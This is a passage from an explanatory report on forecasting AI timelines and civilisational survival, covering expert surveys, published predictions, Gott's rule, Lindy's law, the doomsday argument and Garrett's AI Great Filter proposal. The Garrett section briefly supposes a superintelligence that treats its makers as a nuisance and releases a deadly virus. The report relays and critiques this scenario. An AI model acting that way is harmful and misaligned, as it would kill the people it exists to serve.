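| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | at least 264 in both groups | Non-physical work, better than 90th-percentile professionals | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
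| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | as above | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | 21 |

The forecast date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then jumped 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. AI Impacts also expanded its survey from researchers who had published in two venues to those who had published in six, but researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the others, so the change of sample doesn't explain the jump. The 2026 panel answered a different question, so its later dates don't necessarily mean that forecasts have become later again.

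### Tasks, occupations and wording

Müller and Bostrom admitted that they should have said what "most" professions meant, because it could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Forecasts depend heavily on the threshold. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when machines would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid for. The median answer doubled from 25 years for 90% of tasks to 50 years for 99%.

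AI Impacts asked some respondents about "every task" and others about "all occupations". Both groups were to consider if it was feasible for machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopted them.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

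An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations differ so much. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have predicted when machines would be adopted rather than when they would be capable, despite the instructions.

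Quoting only 2047 therefore means choosing the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two answers, which would give a median between 2047 and 2116. It recommends even more strongly that reports show how widely individual answers vary.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of success within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the first group gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 17 years, and the second group within 34. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved closer between 2022 and 2023. That shift still reflects a real change of opinion, because AI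 Impacts gave the two forms of the question equal weight in both surveys. Even the group with the later forecast in 2023 expected a shorter wait than the combined group had in 2022.

### Assuming arrival this century

The panel's dates of 2050 and 2047 are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by any earlier year is 80% of the conditional figure.

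| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, so the assumption makes the date look roughly seven years earlier. This is approximate, because the median answers to separate questions may not be consistent with each other in the way one person's forecast would be.

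Müller and Bostrom similarly left out anyone who answered "never". That was 4% of respondents for the 50% date but 16.5% for the 90% date, so the 90% date of 2075 comes only from those who named a year.

The panel also had to forecast agreement among its own members, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of them agree that it exists. That could be some time after a system meets the definition. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to reword a result in *Introducing LEAP* after critics showed that it had presented a forecast share of panellists as a probability.

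### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Respondents also estimated how soon much more capable machines would follow human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom asked for the chance that machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of human-level AI. AI Impacts asked about machines vastly better than people at all professions, and about a dramatic acceleration in technological progress. The table gives the median answers.

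| Time after human-level AI | Müller and Bostrom | AI Impacts, 2016 | AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far better machines within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Far better machines within 30 years | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 2 years | – | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 30 years | – | 80% | 80% |

Müller and Bostrom's 75% depends heavily on respondents from the AGI conference, whose median was 90%. The most cited AI researchers gave 50%. Drawing a straight line between the 2023 answers of 10% and 60% gives a 50% chance of superintelligence about 24 years after human-level AI, or around 2071 if human-level AI arrives in 2047.

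*AI 2027* describes a nine-month takeoff that starts when AI can code as well as the best engineer. AI Impacts starts counting only when machines do every task better than people, including AI research. Most of the takeoff in *AI 2027* would be over by then, so the disagreement is larger than it looks.

AI Impacts also described an argument much like I. J. Good's, in which AI doing nearly all research speeds up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The researchers' forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier in 2023, but their view of what would follow did not change.

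### Ninety-five predictions

Surveys collect opinions from people who might never have volunteered a date. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) instead studied published predictions, using a database that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had commissioned. It contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for its arrival.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the year with a 50% chance if there was one, the midpoint if the prediction was a range, and the median if the entry summarised several experts. If a prediction gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" gave the prediction itself or only its upper limit.

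The predictions clustered between 16 and 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala treated 62 of them as expert predictions, and 21 of these (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing. They found this unsurprising, because experts learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody had received that kind of feedback about human-level AI.

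Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet when they compared predictions by experts and others. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument, but they took it to record whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

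Armstrong then counted the predictions again by forecaster's field, and Grace published his results. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* separately removed duplicates, survey summaries and some biased entries, and added a few missing predictions, leaving 65. The last column gives the median predicted date for the entries in that version made since 2000.

| Field | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
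|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ, though the last column includes only six futurists and six "others". AGI researchers expected AI much sooner than other AI researchers did, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The cluster is still present but weaker, with 36% of all predictions between 10 and 25 years ahead.

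A common explanation for why forecasters keep predicting AI in about twenty years is that this is close enough to make their work seem important, but too far away for anyone to check during their career. An honest forecaster could also keep giving the same answer. Someone who gives AI a 3% chance of arriving each year has a median of 0.693/0.03, or about 23 years. If AI hasn't arrived a year later, their median is still 23 years away. The answer should change only if the yearly chance changes, and keeping it at 3% would be harder to defend after the progress since 2022.

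The failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they appear. A prediction made in 1995 could have failed by 2012 only if it put the arrival of AI less than 17 years away. Longer forecasts hadn't yet reached their dates, so any collection of failures contains mostly short ones.

### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Another suspicion is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared the dates when her colleagues expected people to be able to upload their minds to computers with the dates when those colleagues would turn 70, and found that they matched rather well. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine turned this into the Maes-Garreau law, also named after the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date the predictor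 could still expect to be alive.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. This is good evidence against the law as Kelly stated it, but not against a looser tendency to prefer dates within one's lifetime. A 30-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years would fit the looser version even without wishful thinking.

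A better test is whether older people predict shorter waits. If everyone expected AI at about the end of their own life, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by roughly a year. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the correlation between age and predicted wait is −0.017, practically zero. Some individuals may still hope to live until the singularity, but the predictions as a group show no sign of being shaped by that hope.

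The dates in public predictions tend to be about a decade earlier than those in survey answers from similar people, probably because people with exciting opinions are more likely to publish them.

### Too early and too late

Some AI researchers have promised human-level AI in twenty years, and people often dismiss current forecasts on the grounds that researchers have always done so. All six predictions in the database from before 1980 predicted AI in less than 30 years. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled British and American computer scientists about when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level.

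| Answer | Number in Michie's graph |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 17 |
| 50 years | 19 |
| More than 50 years | 25 |

Müller and Bostrom print these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62 and AI Impacts counts 63 respondents, so they are probably numbers of people. Either way, about 70% of the answers were 50 years or more, which meant 2022 or later. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that respondents apparently couldn't choose anything between 20 and 50 years, so the poll gives little information about exact dates. It does show that most researchers were less optimistic than the famous predictions.

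Some later groups were much more pessimistic about the pace of AI. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking AI's fiftieth anniversary, 100 of the 123 people who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

More recently, forecasters have often expected specific advances too late.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
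|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 |
| 33% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | End of 2030 (median expert) | Soon after the survey closed, on one set of problems |
| Tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success, on METR's tests | End of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
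| A famous unsolved mathematical problem | 2050 (AI Impacts, 2023) | September 2026 |

The Olympiad forecasts are from Forecasting Research Institute (2025), and the programming forecasts are from its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The panel also expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks around 2030. At the latest doubling time for METR's 50% horizons, going from 3.1 hours to eight would take only about five months.

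The largest error was in the last row of the table, which covers mathematics problems like the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that when AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers the same question in December 2024, the median answer was about 2054. Less than two years later, AI solved one of the seven, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel came closer, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that it gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

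Armstrong and Sotala argued that people can predict work that needs steady effort, but not work that needs a new insight. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture that mathematicians seldom tried to predict a date for settling. It was also hard to predict when the Navier–Stokes problem would be solved, and the median survey answers were decades too late. If more computing and training can produce such insights, the date of human-level AI may depend more on steady effort than Armstrong and Sotala thought, which would strengthen the case for forecasts based on computing power.

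These surprises don't clearly imply an earlier date for human-level AI. In 2023, researchers expected AI to produce a Millennium-type proof three years after machines could do every task, even though "every task" would include such a proof. The proof came 24 years earlier than they forecast, and machines still can't do everything people do. Other abilities may also arrive decades early. Or mathematics may have been unusually easy for AI, and jobs such as wiring a new house, which the same researchers expected AI to do in 17 years, may take about as long as they thought.

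Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as people who expected it later, so short-term accuracy doesn't settle whose timeline is right either. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecaster was about right on 2025 benchmarks and too low on revenue. The group's median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, but the survey was open to anyone, so it probably overrepresents people who already expected fast progress.

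In a 2022 forecasting tournament summarised by Hadshar, some teams argued against early advanced AI because such forecasts had a poor record, while others argued for it because progress had been faster than predicted. Both claims about the past were correct. Correcting for the famous early predictions would move today's dates later, and correcting for the errors since 2022 would move them earlier. The record therefore supports widening the range of dates much more strongly than shifting it in either direction. Armstrong's own 80% range in 2012 was "something like five to 100 years", or 2017 to 2112, as Gareth John (2016) reports in *The Singularity: Fact or Fiction or Somewhere In-between?*.

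The 2026 panel's dates also need updating because its members answered by 11 May, four months before the Navier–Stokes proof and six months before METR's latest measurements.

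## Estimating from elapsed time: Gott's rule and Lindy's law

Surveys and forecasting models depend on what people know about AI. Another kind of estimate uses little more than how long something has already lasted. People have used it to estimate when AI will arrive and how long civilisation will survive, which the singularity forecasts leave out.

### A visit to the Berlin Wall

In 1969 J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he reasoned that there was a 50% chance he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its existence. If he was at the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed, and it would stand for another 24 years. If he was at the end, three quarters had passed, and it would stand for another two years and eight months. He told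 a friend that there was a 50% chance the Wall's remaining life would fall between those two figures, according to an account quoted in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000). The Wall came down 20 years later.

Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that our position is not special, in this case our position in time. Let t be the present age of something and T its total lifetime. If we observe it at a random moment, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing lasts for more than another k times its present age only if T is greater than (1 + k)t, which means that t/T is less than 1/(1 + k). So

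P(it lasts more than k × t longer) = 1/(1 + k).

Under Gott's rule, a civilisation has a 1 in 40 chance of lasting more than another 39 times its present age, and a 1 in 40 chance of ending before another 1/39 of that age has passed. This leaves a 95% chance of something in between. If the civilisation is t years old, the chance that it ends within the next m years is m/(t + m).

Our species is about 200,000 years old, so the rule gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, with 95% confidence. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, compares this with the average mammal species, which lasts two million years. Treating humans as a typical mammal species gives between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. Gott finds the similarity sobering, but the top of the rule's 95% range is always about 1,500 times the bottom, so the range will overlap with almost any sensible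 estimate.

Gott used the rule to argue for settling space. Human spaceflight was 45 years old when he wrote, so the rule gave an even chance of it ending within another 45. He therefore wanted a self-supporting colony on Mars within that time, and calculated that sending eight colonists would mean transporting about 500 tons of people, equipment and supplies.

### Three uses

Turchin applied the rule to AI research, which he dated from 1951. It was 67 years old when he wrote in 2018, so there was an even chance that it would end within another 67 years, by 2085. He assumed that it would end with the creation of AI, but the rule covers every kind of ending, including a ban, a war or a loss of interest. Each year without AI makes the research a year older and moves the median date two years later, so by 2026 the median was 2101.

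Turchin thought 2085 was probably too late because the number of AI researchers had recently grown about tenfold. If ideas come ten times as fast, another 67 years' worth takes about seven years, which gives 2025. This treats the increase as a single jump. If the field had always grown tenfold each decade and continued to do so, the total research ever done would double every three years, and the median would have been 2021. The chance that AI had still not arrived by the end of 2026 would then have been only 16%. The rule doesn't specify whether to count years or researchers, and the choice moves the median by more than 60 years.

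Scott Alexander's fallback forecast for AI progress uses the same formula. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he counts seven years of rapid progress since 2019, so the chance that the trend ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. Counting from GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model that he dates to 2017, would give 18%.

What counts as an ending matters more. Alexander is estimating when the trend will change, and a trend can also change by speeding up, as the growth of METR's time horizons already has. If the faster growth since 2024 is a new trend, it is about two years old, and the chance of another change within two years is 50%. That change could be in either direction, so the calculation doesn't give the probability that AI progress will slow down.

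The same calculation can estimate how long a civilisation with nuclear weapons will survive. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, so this civilisation is 81 years old and has an 11% chance of ending within ten years, 38% within fifty and 55% within a hundred. It could also end without destruction if the world gave up its nuclear weapons, so 55% is an upper limit on the chance of destruction within a hundred years, if one accepts the rule. The rule doesn't take account of events. It would have given a 21% chance of lasting until 2026 both during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and on a quiet day that year.

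| Subject | Counted from | Age | Median end | 95% range for the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research (Turchin) | 1951 | 67 years in 2018 | 2085 | 1.7 to 2,613 years |
| Rapid AI progress (Alexander) | 2019 | 7 years in 2026 | 2033 | 9 weeks to 273 years |
| Civilisation with nuclear weapons | 1945 | 81 years in 2026 | 2107 | 2 to 3,159 years |

### An era with no age

None of these examples is about life after a singularity. The rule works by multiplying an age, so it can't be applied to an era that hasn't begun. It would not help much just after the era begins either, because it assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment. Gott said he would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage would last, because the guests have come to see its beginning. Similarly, anyone who asks in the first year of superintelligence how long civilisation will last is probably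 asking because the era is new.

To use the rule now, a forecaster has to use the age of something else. The chance of an ending within a century is 55% if they count from the first nuclear weapons and 0.05% if they count from the origin of our species. The figures are compatible, since a nuclear-armed civilisation could end without human extinction, but someone who wants a number for survival after a singularity could pick either. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, cites Gott's figure for our species when discussing how long humanity has to develop the technology it needs to outlast the sun. That figure is based on 200,000 years in which nobody had advanced AI. A singularity is supposed to be a break with the past, so there is little reason to expect an age measured before one to remain a good guide afterwards.

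### Laplace's urn

An older rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives almost the same answers as Gott's. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes it using an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls, where each ball is put back after it is drawn. If every mixture is equally likely at the start and the first n balls drawn are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). The chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1), which is Gott's formula with an extra 1 in the denominator.

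Laplace's rule can be applied to AI by counting each year of research as a trial, which succeeds if someone creates human-level AI. The field began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. It also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, before any failures, which is absurd for such a difficult project.

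Tom Davidson tried to improve on this while he was at Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that his basic model also treats each calendar year as an attempt with a constant but unknown chance of success. His model differs in its prior, the probability assigned before looking at the evidence. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, then after n failures the chance in the following year is 1/(300 + n). The table shows how this affects the chance of AI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020.

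| Research counted from | Gott's rule | Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 12% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1956 | 20% | 20% | 4.2% |
| 2012 (start of the deep learning boom) | 67% | 64% | 5.0% |

The start date largely determines Laplace's answer but hardly affects the last column. If success was always unlikely in any one year, a few decades of failure provide little information. The answer then depends mostly on the first-year chance, which someone has to estimate from other evidence, such as how often researchers achieve similarly ambitious goals.

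Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, puts the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at about 8%, or from 1% to 18% under other reasonable assumptions. His *Report on semi-informative priors* gives 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. He also counted attempts in researcher-years and in computing power. Both have grown quickly, so more of the attempts fall in the near future and the chance of early success rises, as it did when Turchin counted researchers.

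These percentages are low because, by design, they don't take into account what AI systems can do. They were a reasonable starting point in 2021, but a forecaster who still used 8% today would be ignoring most of the evidence, including the recent growth in time horizons.

### Why old things last

Under Lindy's law, the expected remaining life of some things is proportional to their present age. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, traces the name to a 1964 article about comedians' careers and the customers of Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned the idea into a law in 1982, and the writer Nassim Taleb later popularised it. If a book has been in print for forty years, Taleb would expect it to stay in print for another forty. Astronomers have applied the law to signals from other civilisations.

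People state the law in two ways that Ord shows to be incompatible. Some say that the average remaining life equals the present age, while others say this of the median. Both versions fit the formula

P(still there at age T) = (t/T)^α,

with α = 2 for the average and α = 1 for the median. Gott's rule is the case α = 1. Its median is well defined but its average is infinite, because it gives too much weight to enormously long lifetimes. Taleb has also suggested a mechanism that gives α = 1/2, in which the robustness of a thing drifts up and down at random until it falls too low to survive. The table applies all three to the 81 years since 1945.

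| Version | α | Median remaining time | Chance of lasting another century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average remaining life equals age | 2 | 34 years | 20% |
| Median remaining life equals age (Gott) | 1 | 81 years | 45% |
| Randomly drifting robustness | 1/2 | 243 years | 67% |

Alexander writes that a trend will continue "on average" for as long as it already has, but his 22% chance of an ending within two years treats that duration as the median. If the average were seven more years, the chance would be 40%.

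Lindy's law can hold even if things don't get stronger with age. A radioactive atom of an unknown kind has a fixed chance of decaying each second, but the longer it survives, the more likely it is to be a long-lived kind. Its expected remaining life therefore rises, even though the atom hasn't changed. Similarly, 81 years without a civilisation-ending nuclear war are evidence that the yearly risk has been fairly low, but they don't show that people have become better at managing it.

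Ord finds that the law can hold even when the danger grows, provided the growth is not too fast and its scale is uncertain. It fails when the danger grows exponentially, as the risk of death does in human old age. If new technology multiplies the risk to civilisation every decade, a long record of survival is much less reassuring than Gott's rule implies.

### Known lifetimes

Gott has tested his rule many times. On the day his 1993 article appeared, he listed the 44 shows running on and off Broadway. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the 95% ranges the rule gave for them. Of the 313 world leaders in power that day, about 94% left office within the 95% ranges it gave for them.

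This record is weaker support than it seems. Suppose everyone lived to exactly 80, and we predicted that each person would live for as many more years as they had already lived. The prediction would be too low for the first 40 years of every life and too high for the last 40, so it would err equally often in each direction. But it would give a ten-year-old only ten more years, and a 70-year-old another 70. Ord calls such estimates well calibrated but inaccurate, and proves that this calibration holds whatever the true pattern of lifetimes. Gott's tests therefore mainly confirm that he chose his subjects at random points in their lives.

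The physicist Carlton Caves made a similar objection in 2000, using examples with obvious time scales. The rule gives a woman at her fiftieth birthday party an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. In another example, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and sees that it has run for 20. Gott's rule gives the prisoner a two in three chance of at least ten more minutes, but exactly ten are left.

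Caves then collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. For each of the six dogs older than ten, he offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying "I don't do bets". *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) reports that all six had died and that Caves would have won $6,000. Gott had replied that the rule applies to all 24 dogs, or to one picked at random, and not to a group selected for being old. That is correct, but it concedes the main point, which is that once we know a particular dog is twelve, we should use what we know about twelve-year-old dogs.

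Caves also found a missing step in the usual derivation. Long-lived things are in progress more of the time, so finding something in progress at a random moment is evidence that it will have a long life. Including this evidence exactly cancels the argument for expecting a short one, leaving our prior expectations minus the lifetimes that the present age has ruled out. Gott's rule follows only if the prior probability of a lifetime T is proportional to 1/T², a distribution with no typical lifetime.

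Gott answers that intelligent species may have a typical lifetime, but that nobody knows what it is. The two nearly agree on this point, since Caves calls the rule the "best bet" when one can't identify any time scale. They differ over how often that happens. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so Gott's rule gave it an even chance of lasting another 123 years. Caves thought that institutions depend on the people who run them, and a model with a constant risk of closure and an average remaining life of 60 years gives only a 13% chance.

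His objection succeeds against Turchin's date of 2085, because we have plenty of evidence about how fast AI is improving. It is less decisive for civilisation's survival, since we have no other technological civilisations to compare with ours. But we know something about the particular dangers, and Caves thinks humanity's survival depends on what people do about them.

### Counting births

The doomsday argument uses numbers of people instead of years. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived it in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989, according to *Is Many Likelier than Few?* In an analogy, one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone draws number 7 from one of them. That draw is 100 times as likely from the urn with 10 balls, so the ball probably came from that one.

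About 117 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the human race will end either soon, after 200 billion births in total, or much later, after 200 trillion, and that the ordinary evidence puts the chance of an early end at 1%. If each of us is a random member of the whole human race, a birth rank near 117 billion is 1,000 times as likely if the end comes early. This raises the odds of an early end from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%. Unlike Gott's rule, this version needs an initial estimate of the danger, which it then increases.

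Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* applies Gott's simpler method to births. There is a 50% chance that we are in the middle half of all births, in which case between 39 and 351 billion are still to come. At 132 million births a year, they would take between 295 and 2,659 years. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* gets its headline figure by using 95% confidence. The median is about 890 years, compared with 200,000 when Gott counts years, because so many of the births have been recent. The estimates based on births assume a steady birth rate and would double if it halved.

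Two common objections to the argument fail. The first is that early humans using it would have wrongly predicted extinction long before now. But a rule that is right for 95% of people is wrong for the rest, and the earliest people are among them. The second is that a birth rank can't cause a catastrophe. But birth rank only has to be evidence of how many people will ever live, just as the number on a ball drawn from an urn is evidence of how many balls the urn holds.

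Philosophers call this group the reference class, and it is harder to say who belongs to it. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* points out that reasonable changes to the class could alter the probabilities tenfold. If the class excludes descendants with computers implanted in their brains, its "end" could be the moment when everyone gets an implant, and the argument would be no evidence of extinction. The difficulty is particularly serious for a singularity, after which most minds might not be human.

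*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) replies with an analogy from geography. Someone born at 56 degrees north can use the number of people born further south to estimate the number born further north, whether the group is a country or a continent. Each group has its own total, so estimates for different groups don't contradict each other. This is a good answer if we choose the groups without bias, but in history we can see only the landmarks behind us, and we tend to choose recent ones because they seem important. Turchin, for example, also considers the group of people who know about this kind of reasoning. Their number doubles every five to ten years, and he infers that we are probably about a decade from the end of AI development or of the world, but the same calculation would fit a subject that was about to go out of fashion.

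The most common reply accepts the reference class and adds our existence as further evidence. Under the self-indication assumption, which *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* defends, a larger total population makes any given person more likely to exist, so our existence favours the long future. In the example, the long future has 1,000 times as many people, so our existence multiplies its odds by 1,000. That exactly cancels the doomsday argument and brings the chance of an early end back to 1%. Caves found the same cancellation for lifetimes, using years instead of people.

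The self-indication assumption also implies, awkwardly, that if two theories of the universe fit every observation equally well but one predicts a trillion times as many people, a philosopher should be almost certain of the one with more people without doing any experiment. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) observes that the doomsday argument is just as presumptuous in the other direction, because it gives near certainty about a distant future that no one has seen.

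Cancelling Carter and Leslie's version doesn't necessarily refute Gott's. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) examines another way to cancel the doomsday argument, using everything an observer knows and no reference class, and finds it unclear whether this also defeats Gott's rule. Caves's analysis suggests this is because Gott's rule can survive the cancellation if the prior already has the right shape, but the prediction then comes from the prior and not from our place in history. The initial 1% in the doomsday example also has to come from evidence about war, disease and technology. It is still disputed whether our birth rank should raise it to 91%.

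## Garrett's estimate of 100 to 200 years

Gott's rule and the doomsday argument draw only on humanity's own history, but astronomers have also looked for evidence elsewhere in the galaxy. If technical civilisations usually lasted a long time, there might be many of them, yet astronomers have found none in more than sixty years of searching. In 2024 the British astronomer Michael Garrett, director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, proposed that AI is the reason they have found none. He estimated that a typical civilisation lasts only 100 to 200 years once it has radio.

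### The Drake equation and the Great Filter

The astronomer Frank Drake wrote his equation in 1961 as a rough way to estimate N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that we could detect:

N = R* · fp · ne · fl · fi · fc · L.

R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of them with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets around each of those. Life begins on a fraction fl of the habitable planets, intelligence develops on a fraction fi of the planets with life, and a fraction fc of the intelligent species build technology that we could detect. Multiplied together, these six terms give the number of new detectable civilisations each year. L is the average number of years that each stays detectable. If one appears every century and stays detectable for 200 years, there are two at any time.

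In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" Most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years, about a thousandth of its age, so another civilisation could have done it long ago. The absence of any sign of other civilisations is now called the Great Silence.

The Great Filter is Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. According to Naudé's summary in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), the chance that a planet produces such a civilisation is the product of the chances of all the steps on the way. One extremely improbable step is therefore enough to keep the galaxy silent. It could be a step we have already passed, such as the origin of life, or one still ahead.

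### AI before other planets

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, puts the filter ahead of us. His argument has five steps:

1. Every technical civilisation develops AI early in its history, and superintelligence later.
2. Both can destroy it. Rival groups will put AI into their weapons, and its fast decisions could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. A superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance that uses too much energy and space, and release a deadly virus.
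3. A civilisation on several planets could survive the loss of one, learn from it, and test dangerous AI in isolation.
4. AI advances much faster than space travel. Superintelligence may be a few decades away, but a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take many decades or even centuries.
5. Disaster therefore comes first, and L is about 100 to 200 years.

Garrett puts this estimate into the Drake equation as L. The first three terms multiply to about 0.1 a year. He sets the product of the next three at 0.1 as well, which he calls highly optimistic. This gives N of about 0.01 × L, or one or two civilisations in the galaxy at any time. Present radio telescopes cover only a small part of the sky at once, so they would almost certainly miss them. Garrett concludes that governments urgently need to regulate AI, though he also thinks this may be impossible.

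### An assumed lifetime

Garrett's figure of 100 to 200 years is a judgement rather than a calculation. He compares two rates of progress, judges which goal will be reached first, and assumes that other civilisations follow the same course. Some other estimates of L, such as John Sotos's for biotechnology, start from a yearly probability of disaster, but Garrett doesn't give one.

Readers of Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raised other objections. One complained that Garrett assumes his conclusion and fits the evidence to it. Another doubted that settling other planets would help, because a hostile superintelligence could get there before the settlers. Garrett expects AI to be a key tool for space travel, so faster progress in AI might bring settlement forward too.

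The match with observations adds little support for Garrett's estimate, because almost any value of L would match. The table gives the typical distance to the nearest civilisation if civilisations are spread evenly through a disc 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 light-years thick. In the last column, the three terms for life, intelligence and technology are a million times smaller than Garrett's.

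| L | N, Garrett's terms | Distance to the nearest | N, terms a million times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 2 | 30,000 light-years | 0.000002 |
| 10,000 years | 100 | 4,000 light-years | 0.0001 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 | 500 light-years | 0.01 |
| 100 million years | 1 million | 100 light-years | 1 |

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites an estimate that radio emissions like ours are detectable from about 59 light-years away. We would therefore probably miss even civilisations that lasted 100 million years, if they stayed at home and used radio as we do. Garrett also acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below his for the middle terms. With the values in the last column, we should expect to find nobody even if civilisations last a million years.

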